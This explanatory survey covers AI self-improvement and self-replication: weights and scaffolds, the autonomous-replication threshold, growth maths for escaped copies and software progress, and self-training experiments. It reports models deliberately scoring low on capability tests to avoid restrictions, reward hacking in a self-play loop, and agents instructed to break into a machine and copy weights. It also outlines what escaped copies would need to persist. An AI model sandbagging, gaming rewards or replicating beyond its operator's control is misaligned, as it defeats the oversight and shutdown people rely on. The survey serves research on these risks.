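# AI agents that train themselves or replicate: what the evidence shows and what would change it

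## What it means for an agent to train itself or to replicate

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Companies use agents to write programs, run experiments and operate computers, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Training a language model and setting one up on a server are both done on computers, so agents can do parts of both. People call it self-improvement when an agent trains itself, and self-replication when it sets up a copy of itself.

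Both ideas are older than language models. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could reproduce by carrying a description of itself, and in the 1960s I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more capable successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from this early work to present-day agents. Both ideas have since become practical concerns. An operator can switch off a program on its own machines, but it may not be able to find or reach copies elsewhere. And if a system changes itself, the results of earlier safety tests may no longer hold.

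### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a very large file of numbers called weights. A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training adjusts the weights, which together hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights treats them as the critical thing to defend, because a thief who obtains them gets the product of the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing.

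Weights do nothing until other software runs them. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It includes the standing instructions, the memory, the descriptions of the available tools and the code that decides when to stop. A tool may be a web browser, a command line or a program that sends email. If the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, the scaffold recognises the text as a command, runs it, and adds the list to what the model reads next. Most of a scaffold is ordinary code and plain text, so an agent with access to the scaffold's files can edit them.

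An agent also needs computers, often of two kinds in different places. The scaffold can run on a laptop or a cheap rented server, but the weights need specialised chips with a lot of memory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and one with 122 billion on two. Both models were versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the weights and run them.

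### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to be useful. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent.

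Post-training includes several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the weights until the model gives answers like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises each one, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

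Each method needs data that people once supplied by hand, such as example answers or scores. A model can now produce this data itself, and this is the most common way models take part in their own training.

### Four things that people call self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-evolve") does not distinguish between projects with very different ambitions. Notation from *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) helps to separate them. It represents an agent as a pair (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the weights and *C* is the changeable code and text around them.

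**Changing one's own weights.** The agent goes from (*W*, *C*) to (*W′*, *C*). This usually happens through self-training, in which the model generates data or rewards and an ordinary training procedure uses them to update the same model. A model can also edit its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights found a corrupted block of numbers in a damaged copy of itself and repaired it without any training. Changes to the weights last and can affect everything the model does, for better or worse.

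**Rewriting one's scaffold.** The agent goes from (*W*, *C*) to (*W*, *C′*), for example by writing itself a better search tool, reorganising its memory or changing its own instructions. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates. How far they can improve an agent is disputed. *Audit the Scaffold* accepts that frozen weights plausibly set an ultimate limit, but warns against taking them as proof that improvement will soon level off, since an agent that writes new tools can keep extending what it can do. Some systems change both weights and scaffold. *SIA* (2026) presents one such agent and contrasts it with earlier designs that edit only the scaffold.

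**Training a different model.** The agent stays (*W*, *C*) while another set of weights improves. An agent that fine-tunes a small open-weight model has shown engineering skill, but it has gained nothing itself, except perhaps a new tool. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an extreme case. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote a 1,791-byte program that trains a tiny model to reproduce the same program, which then trains the next tiny model. This replicates the tiny models but not Opus, because none of Opus's weights pass into them.

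**Speeding up a company's research.** Agents write code and run experiments for the people building the next model. Chen and colleagues relay Anthropic's account that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, while choosing which problems to pursue remained the bottleneck. The agents help the company improve its models faster, but no single agent improves itself, and people still make at least some of the decisions.

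The last two can turn into recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor and that successor takes over the work of building a still better one. A single improvement, however large, is only one turn of the loop. Whether later turns are easier or harder is a separate question.

It also matters who decides that a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues distinguish cases where a person reviews each change, cases where an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the results, and closed loops in which the system generates, checks and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers in their survey are of the second kind. They call a system "open-ended" only if it also changes the standard by which it judges itself, and few papers cover such systems. They acknowledge that this may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, since the most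 advanced work happens inside laboratories that outsiders cannot see.

### Three things that people call replication

An agent with a large task can start more instances of the same model, called subagents, and divide the work among them. *From Text to Life* (2024) defines self-replication broadly enough to include subagents, since it counts "siblings" that divide up a task as an early form of self-replication. Ordinarily, though, starting subagents doesn't move the model's weights. The subagents run on the operator's own computers, or on servers the operator pays for, and they stop when the operator stops them.

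Copying a model to a new machine is a different task. The agent has to transfer or download the model's weights, install the software that runs it, start it, and confirm that it responds. If the model is not the agent's own, the experiment shows that the agent can install a model, and the resulting system is different from the agent and possibly weaker.

In the strict sense, an agent replicates only if it copies its own weights and scaffold to a machine that its operator does not control, and the copy can keep running on its own. Shutting down the original would then not stop the copy.

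All three can occur in one experiment. Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a second computer and set up a working copy there. With the open-weight Qwen models, the first agent broke in and then started a subagent, which copied Qwen's weights, scaffold and instructions across. The result was a copy of the agent itself. Claude and GPT models attempted the same task, but the weights they copied were also Qwen's. A success by Claude in this experiment therefore left a Qwen agent on the second machine, with Claude still where it had been all along. (The researchers owned both machines, so the second one only stood in for a computer outside the operator's control.)

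Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because they are closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The scaffold may be on a customer's laptop, with permission to read every file there, but the weights are on the developer's servers. As Hintze points out, a language model also normally cannot read its own weights from the inside, although an agent with access to the weights file could copy it like any other file.

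An agent built on a closed model could still copy its scaffold, its memory and the password-like key that gives it access to the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) counts an agent as persisting through replication if it starts new instances in the cloud and passes them its keys, policies and memory. With a closed model, this persistence is fragile because every new instance still sends its text to the developer's servers, and the developer can cancel the key.

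The model could partly distil itself into a new set of weights. Hintze tried something close to this by using samples from one of the smallest pre-trained models to train a "child" model. The process took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and days of processor time, and the child acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. Copying the weight file is exact and takes almost no time or computation by comparison. So to replicate in the strict sense, a closed model must first obtain its weights, through theft from the developer's servers, a leak or publication. An open-weight model skips this step because its weights are already available for download.

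Agents that work inside an AI company are a special case because they may have much more direct access to the weights. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the evaluator METR, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could in principle use the company's own computers, in which case the weights would not have to leave the company.

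### Autonomous replication and adaptation

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threshold called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Agents meet it if they can acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to "novel challenges they encounter in ..." (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023).

A post by one of the organisation's researchers, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, spells out what this would take, with the caveat that it is a rough attempt and no official definition. The agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with a computer to work on, internet access, some money, and a copy of its own weights and scaffold. From there it has to

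- earn more than it spends on its own upkeep and computing,
- use the money to obtain more computing power,
- install its weights and scaffold on the new systems and fix whatever goes wrong, and
- adapt when conditions change, for example when a website closes or a test for detecting bots works differently.

The copies must end up with roughly the same starting resources as the original. This condition explains why the definition includes earning and adapting as well as copying. A copy disappears when it can no longer pay for its server, and an agent with only one way to earn money fails if that source of income ends. If each copy starts with about as much as its parent did, the process can repeat without people, and the number of agents grows as long as they make copies faster than others remove them. The researcher worried that nobody could easily put a limit on the harm from a system that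 had reached this point.

The threshold assumes that the agent already has its weights, so the test leaves out the obstacle every closed model faces, which is obtaining them. Earning money may be less essential than the definition implies. An agent could break into computers instead of renting them, as the post mentions, or a human accomplice could pay the bills. Failing at freelance work therefore does not show that an agent is harmless. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes a version of the threshold from Anthropic that puts more weight on exploiting security flaws and deceiving people.

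### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Three questions apply to any study of self-training or replication: whether the agent can do it, whether it tends to do it when nobody has asked, and whether it has the opportunity, given where it runs and what it is allowed to access. Bengio and colleagues divide loss of control in general in nearly the same way, into capability, propensity and deployment environment. METR sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, terms borrowed from criminal investigation. "Motive" here need not imply an inner life, since a tendency is a pattern in what an agent does.

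Most experiments answer only one of these questions. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and say that they measured capability, so their results are no evidence that an agent would replicate unprompted. They also supplied the opportunity by giving the agents a reachable computer with a known kind of security flaw and no other defences. In a different experiment, an agent might copy a file of weights unasked because the test environment left it in plain view. That would be some evidence about the agent's tendency but very little about its ability, since any program can copy a file.

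Opportunity is the part that people control most directly. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud servers may run on the same weights, but only the second has an obvious way to start new machines. An operator can change this in an afternoon by granting or withdrawing permissions, without changing the model.

Ability and tendency are hard to tell apart in test results. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks a skill, that a poor scaffold held it back, or that it did not use a skill it has.

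## When copying or self-improvement would keep growing without people

An agent that copies or improves itself once may get no further. The copy may run out of money within a day, and the next improvement may take twice as long to find as the last. Whether replication grows or declines depends on how many new copies each copy makes before it disappears. For self-improvement, the deciding number is how much better software becomes each time the total research effort behind it doubles.

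### Copies and losses

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, *R*, for how many people each infected person infects. For agents, *R* is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down, its money runs out or it breaks. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose that each copy makes a new one every 3 days and survives for 6 days on average. Then *R* is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The birth rate is 1/3 per day and the death rate is 1/6, so the population grows at a rate of 1/6 per day and doubles about every 4 days. This calculation uses the standard equation for animal populations, in which numbers change in proportion to the population, at a rate equal to births minus deaths. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the same equation. Now suppose that the copies remain just as skilled, but defenders get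 quicker and cut their mean life to 2 days. *R* falls to 0.67, and the population halves about every 4 days until none are left.

*R* shows whether the number of copies will grow or shrink, but not how fast. Copies that reproduce every 3 hours and last 6 hours also have an *R* of 2, but they double about every 4 hours, which leaves defenders far less time.

When there are only a few copies, chance affects whether they die out. With constant birth and death rates, a population that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/*R*, so even at *R* = 2, half of all single escapes die out. If ten copies escape at that same *R*, the chance of extinction is about one in a thousand. At *R* = 0.67, one escaped copy still leads to a total of three on average, counting itself. Finding a handful of copies in the wild would therefore not show whether *R* was above 1.

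The birth rate depends on how often an agent can get access to a machine, transfer the weights and start a working copy. If it tries once a day and succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it makes a copy about every 3 days, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. If success at one step falls to 35%, the wait doubles and *R* drops from 2 to 1. For a closed model, the birth rate is zero until the agent obtains the model's weights. Tests of these skills help estimate the birth rate but not the death rate, which depends on defenders. A doubling time measured in a laboratory where nobody hunts for the copies also leaves out the effect of defenders.

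To reproduce, a copy must also earn more than its rent. If a suitable processor rents for 2.50 dollars an hour, a copy that needs one must earn 60 dollars a day to break even. A copy of the larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues ran would need two processors, and so 120 dollars a day. Suppose a copy using one processor earns 80 dollars a day and must give each new copy its first day's rent. It saves the 60 dollars in 3 days, as in the first example. If it earns only 70 dollars a day, saving takes 6 days and *R* falls from 2 to 1.

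Each copy is likely to earn less as numbers grow, since copies of one model would offer the same services to the same customers. They would also share the same weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect them all. Ord gives the usual equation for this kind of overcrowding, in which a drag on growth starts small and increases with the population until growth stops. The early part of the curve looks exponential whether it levels off at a hundred copies or a million. An agent that breaks into computers avoids paying rent for them, but it may be shut down sooner if the owners notice that their processors are busy.

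### Improvements that speed up the next improvement

The corresponding number for self-improvement is *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data, post-training and scaffolds. Its quality has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, by running either twice as many AI researchers or better ones.

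The research organisation Forethought explains the idea with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. The next doubling takes the pair three months if it requires six papers, which is slower than the first, but only a month and a half if it requires three. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

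The general rule follows in three steps.

1. By the definition of *r*, one doubling of software multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce.
3. Dividing the work by the workforce, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

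For *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 days, the next three take 71, 50 and 35, and infinitely many doublings would take about 341 days in total, though some limit would stop the growth before then. For *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first four take 100, 200, 400 and 800 days. For *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

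The rule assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, though in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by *p*, which is smaller when parallel work helps less. With *p* at 0.5, the factor for *r* = 2 rises from 0.71 to 0.84, and the factor for *r* = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.41. Both the speed-up and the slowdown become more gradual, but the threshold stays at *r* = 1.

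Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Forethought works through a case with *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of *r*

Estimates of *r* come from the history of human research, usually by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central figures for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its own estimate to between 1 and 4 to include new abilities and better post-training, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware. Both adjustments are judgements,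 and each is about as large as the gap between a value of *r* that gives runaway growth and one at which growth fizzles out.

Later estimates have not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts computing power as well as people among the inputs, so its figure measures a slightly different quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates separate returns for running AI researchers more efficiently and for widening the range of tasks they can do. The table includes only the efficiency figure.

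| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software progress on fixed hardware | not given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same, after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 across the three |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Return on all research inputs | 1 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

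The central values lean slightly towards acceleration, but most of the ranges extend well above and below 1. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows why. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives exactly 1. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would give 2.1 with the same inputs, and another of 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale, which would give 0.8.

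The consequences differ greatly within these ranges. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

People still do part of the research, so a different test applies today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, even when they accept a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they think is too high. They also expect the figure to be rising. On this evidence, progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though this result depends on rough inputs.

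### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger workforce does not bring more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

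Economists describe this with a formula in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold (2 to the power of 5, or 32, if the two inputs have equal weights). A ceiling like that rules out a runaway but would still allow ten years of software progress in four months.

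Whether self-improvement could keep accelerating depends on how well labour can replace computing power, and estimates of this are too uncertain to settle the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated it with two models, using limited data for both. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so self-improvement could keep accelerating. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other.

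Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also argues that researchers can learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and move to work that needs few chips, such as improving scaffolds.

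The reply that more efficient software allows more experiments works only if the experiments stay the same size. If a useful experiment must be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run, then more efficient software enlarges both and the number of experiments stays the same. So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments reliably predict results at large scale, and sometimes they don't. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power, so a company confined to small runs might have underrated it. They add that historical estimates of *r* may be too high because growing computing power made some of the past software gains possible.

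Data may also run short, since the supply of human text grows slowly. In mathematics and programming, models can instead practise on problems that a computer can check, but in biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

### Steps that take real time

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build the generation time. Many economic models leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, capability can head to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With any minimum generation time this cannot happen, no matter how much each generation adds.

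Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they can cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain for a more capable model. They can also improve an existing model through post-training, which takes less time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero, because the quickest improvement loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

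Ord's argument against infinite growth is convincing, but it does little to rule out very fast progress. If each generation took a month and doubled software quality, software would be 4,096 times better after a year. Ord similarly notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year, with no explosion in the mathematical sense.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

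The derivation of *r* assumed that AI does all the research. If people must still do some of it, their work limits how fast research can go. In Tadepalli's model, research needs many different tasks, and doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. With the values he uses, automating half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises that limit to about 370-fold.

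In this model, AI never automates every task, but growth can still run away if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough. For that to happen, AI must keep taking over new tasks and must also keep needing less computing power to run, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so this result cannot be used to rebut the objection about scarce chips.

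The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ord objects to using this measure to track an intelligence explosion because a model could reach an unlimited time horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. If the tasks that only humans can do require those abilities, the estimated capability return is too high.

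Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could start fast and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, the total cost only halves. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with new model designs. A sudden burst of progress could therefore stop once AI has made the easier improvements.

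### What theory cannot settle

No single measurement of *r* can show that a runaway has begun. Ord explains that whether growth explodes depends on the whole future course of the returns, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. A value above 1 is evidence of acceleration only in the year it was measured. Near the threshold, small differences in *r* lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI capability are too noisy to detect those differences.

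How far a runaway would go is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which they put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first system that can automate AI research. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. Under these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

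Better data could reduce some of this uncertainty. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs, more than all his other inputs combined. AI companies have much of the relevant data, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

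## Experiments in which a model produces its own training data or updates its own weights

Theory leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Self-training experiments offer small-scale evidence, because a model goes through the same training loop several times and researchers can measure the gain from each round. Only the model's weights change in these experiments, while in other studies an agent rewrites its scaffold or trains a different model.

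### The basic loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of the loop in *STaR*, and later systems still follow its outline. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, thousands of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each round had four steps.

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
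3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on the reasoning that remains.
4. The improved model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until its score stops rising.

The final model scored 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. That was 12.5 percentage points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and about the same as a model 30 times larger.

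In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and removing the hint from the training example. This method requires questions whose answers are already known.

In many later systems the model also writes the questions. These systems must check the questions as well as the answers, and the questions must be of the right difficulty, since a model learns little from a problem that it always or never solves. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write training data, distinguishes training problems, which must fall within a range of difficulty that suits the model, from exam questions, which can be as hard as possible.

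### Training on unchecked output

A model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked output tends to get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. Later models predicted real text less well and made errors the original would never have made. The researchers call this model collapse.

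Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual fact, and each generation learns from a thousand sentences written by the last. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of those sentences mentions the fact, in which case no later generation can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in simple statistical models this process eventually removes all variety, even if each generation copies its data perfectly.

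One remedy is to keep some real data. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. In the example above, a lost fact would have about a one in ten chance of returning in each generation.

Checking the output is a different remedy, because the check adds information the model did not have. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, training on all its answers mostly teaches it wrong ones, but a reliable check can filter those out before training. The collapse result concerns indiscriminate training on generated text, so it does not show that a training loop with a good check must fail.

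### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) judged the training data a model wrote by how well the model scored after training on it. In the main experiment with their system, SEAL, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Fine-tuning on these statements changes the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

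The model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and training reinforces the set that most improves the model's score. An inner loop trains the passage's content into the weights, and an outer loop trains the model to write notes that are easier to learn from.

Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Using notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. When the model had to learn 200 passages at once, the outer loop helped less, raising the score from 41.0% with notes from the untrained model to 43.8%.

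A second experiment used visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. The model chose from a list of options, written by people, for how to vary the example puzzles and how fast to train on them. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but settings designed by people reached 100%. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings.

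SEAL can modify itself only within narrow limits. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle write any code to modify itself, whereas SEAL fills in a fixed template and a fixed procedure applies the result. The method is also slow because judging each set of notes requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

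### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

SEAL relies on passages and questions from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses neither and instead has a model invent programming puzzles. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model is then given two of these three and has to work out the third, which may be the program, the output or an input that would produce it. Python checks the answer.

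A new puzzle enters the training pool only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output when run twice. The model also earns a reward for writing puzzles of suitable difficulty. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *p*, except that puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. A puzzle it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125.

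Training runs continuously in small steps rather than in separate rounds. The researchers started it with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Absolute Zero tested its models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that they had not practised on. The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. But that model started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero's model scored only 46.8 when it started from the same version. So the results do not show that problems invented by a model are generally better than problems chosen by people.

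Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2. Learning to write better puzzles contributed little, since training the model only to solve them lowered the average score by just 1.4 points.

The Llama version occasionally wrote disturbing text while reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Isolated passages like this cannot show that training gave the model such a goal, but the researchers took them as a reason for people to keep overseeing these training loops.

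### What happens when researchers remove the check

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with and without the filter on new puzzles. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They also varied how the loop scored answers. Some runs compared them with Python's real output, while others rewarded agreement among the model's answers across 16 attempts.

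Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter on, even when the model was rewarded only for agreement, but fell below 1% in every run with the filter off.

The runs failed in two ways. When the model was rewarded for agreeing with itself, it learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps its answers were almost always consistent and almost always wrong. This is reward hacking, because the model raised its score without doing the task. When Python's output set the reward, the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

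A filter that wrongly passes even a small share of programs can do damage that ordinary tests don't detect. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, test accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy during training nearly tripled. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20% of those programs, but 0.4% when they let through 40%.

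In a toy programming language where every valid program has exactly one output, scoring against real outputs prevented the collapse without the filter, although the model did not clearly improve. The loop needs problems with definite answers, which either a filter or the language itself can guarantee. Ordinary language does not guarantee this. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests this as a reason why self-play, in which a model learns by setting itself challenges, stagnates early with language but has worked so well in games.

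A strict filter also could not keep the loop supplied with new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed puzzles entered the pool. The model kept learning from old puzzles for a while, then stopped improving.

### ClawLoop: an agent that trains on its own office tasks

*ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop from short puzzles to agents that work with files and a command line. In each five-stage round, Qwen3.6-27B creates the tasks, attempts them and analyses its own failures, without help from a stronger model.

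1. The model writes programs that build folders of files and compute the correct answers. It produces 1,024 candidate tasks, such as combining sales records with a product list.
2. Automatic tests reject faulty tasks. A reference solution must pass, and an untouched folder must fail, since otherwise the agent could earn a reward for doing nothing.
3. The model attempts each remaining task eight times. A task stays if the model succeeds between one and five times.
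4. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts, followed by reinforcement learning, updates the weights.
5. The updated model attempts a separate set of tasks and summarises why it failed. The next round's tasks target those weaknesses.

The researchers ran three rounds and compared the result with ClawGym, an earlier method that trains a model once on tasks and solutions from stronger models.

| Benchmark | Before training | ClawGym | ClawLoop |
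|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 46.3 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | 69.3 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ClawGym-Bench | 67.6 | 61.9 | 68.4 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are substantial. Yang and colleagues call the gain on ClawGym-Bench comparable, but it is only 0.8 points on a test with 200 tasks, which could easily be chance. They also chose three rounds after seeing scores on two of the benchmarks level off, so they partly used test results to decide when to stop.

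Smaller Qwen models improved when they trained on the same tasks. The 4-billion-weight model rose from 32.4 to 48.0 on Claw-Eval-Live, compared with 36.8 when trained on ClawGym's data. The data may not explain the whole difference, because the ClawLoop version used reinforcement learning and the ClawGym version used supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models did not improve themselves, since the larger model had designed their training tasks.

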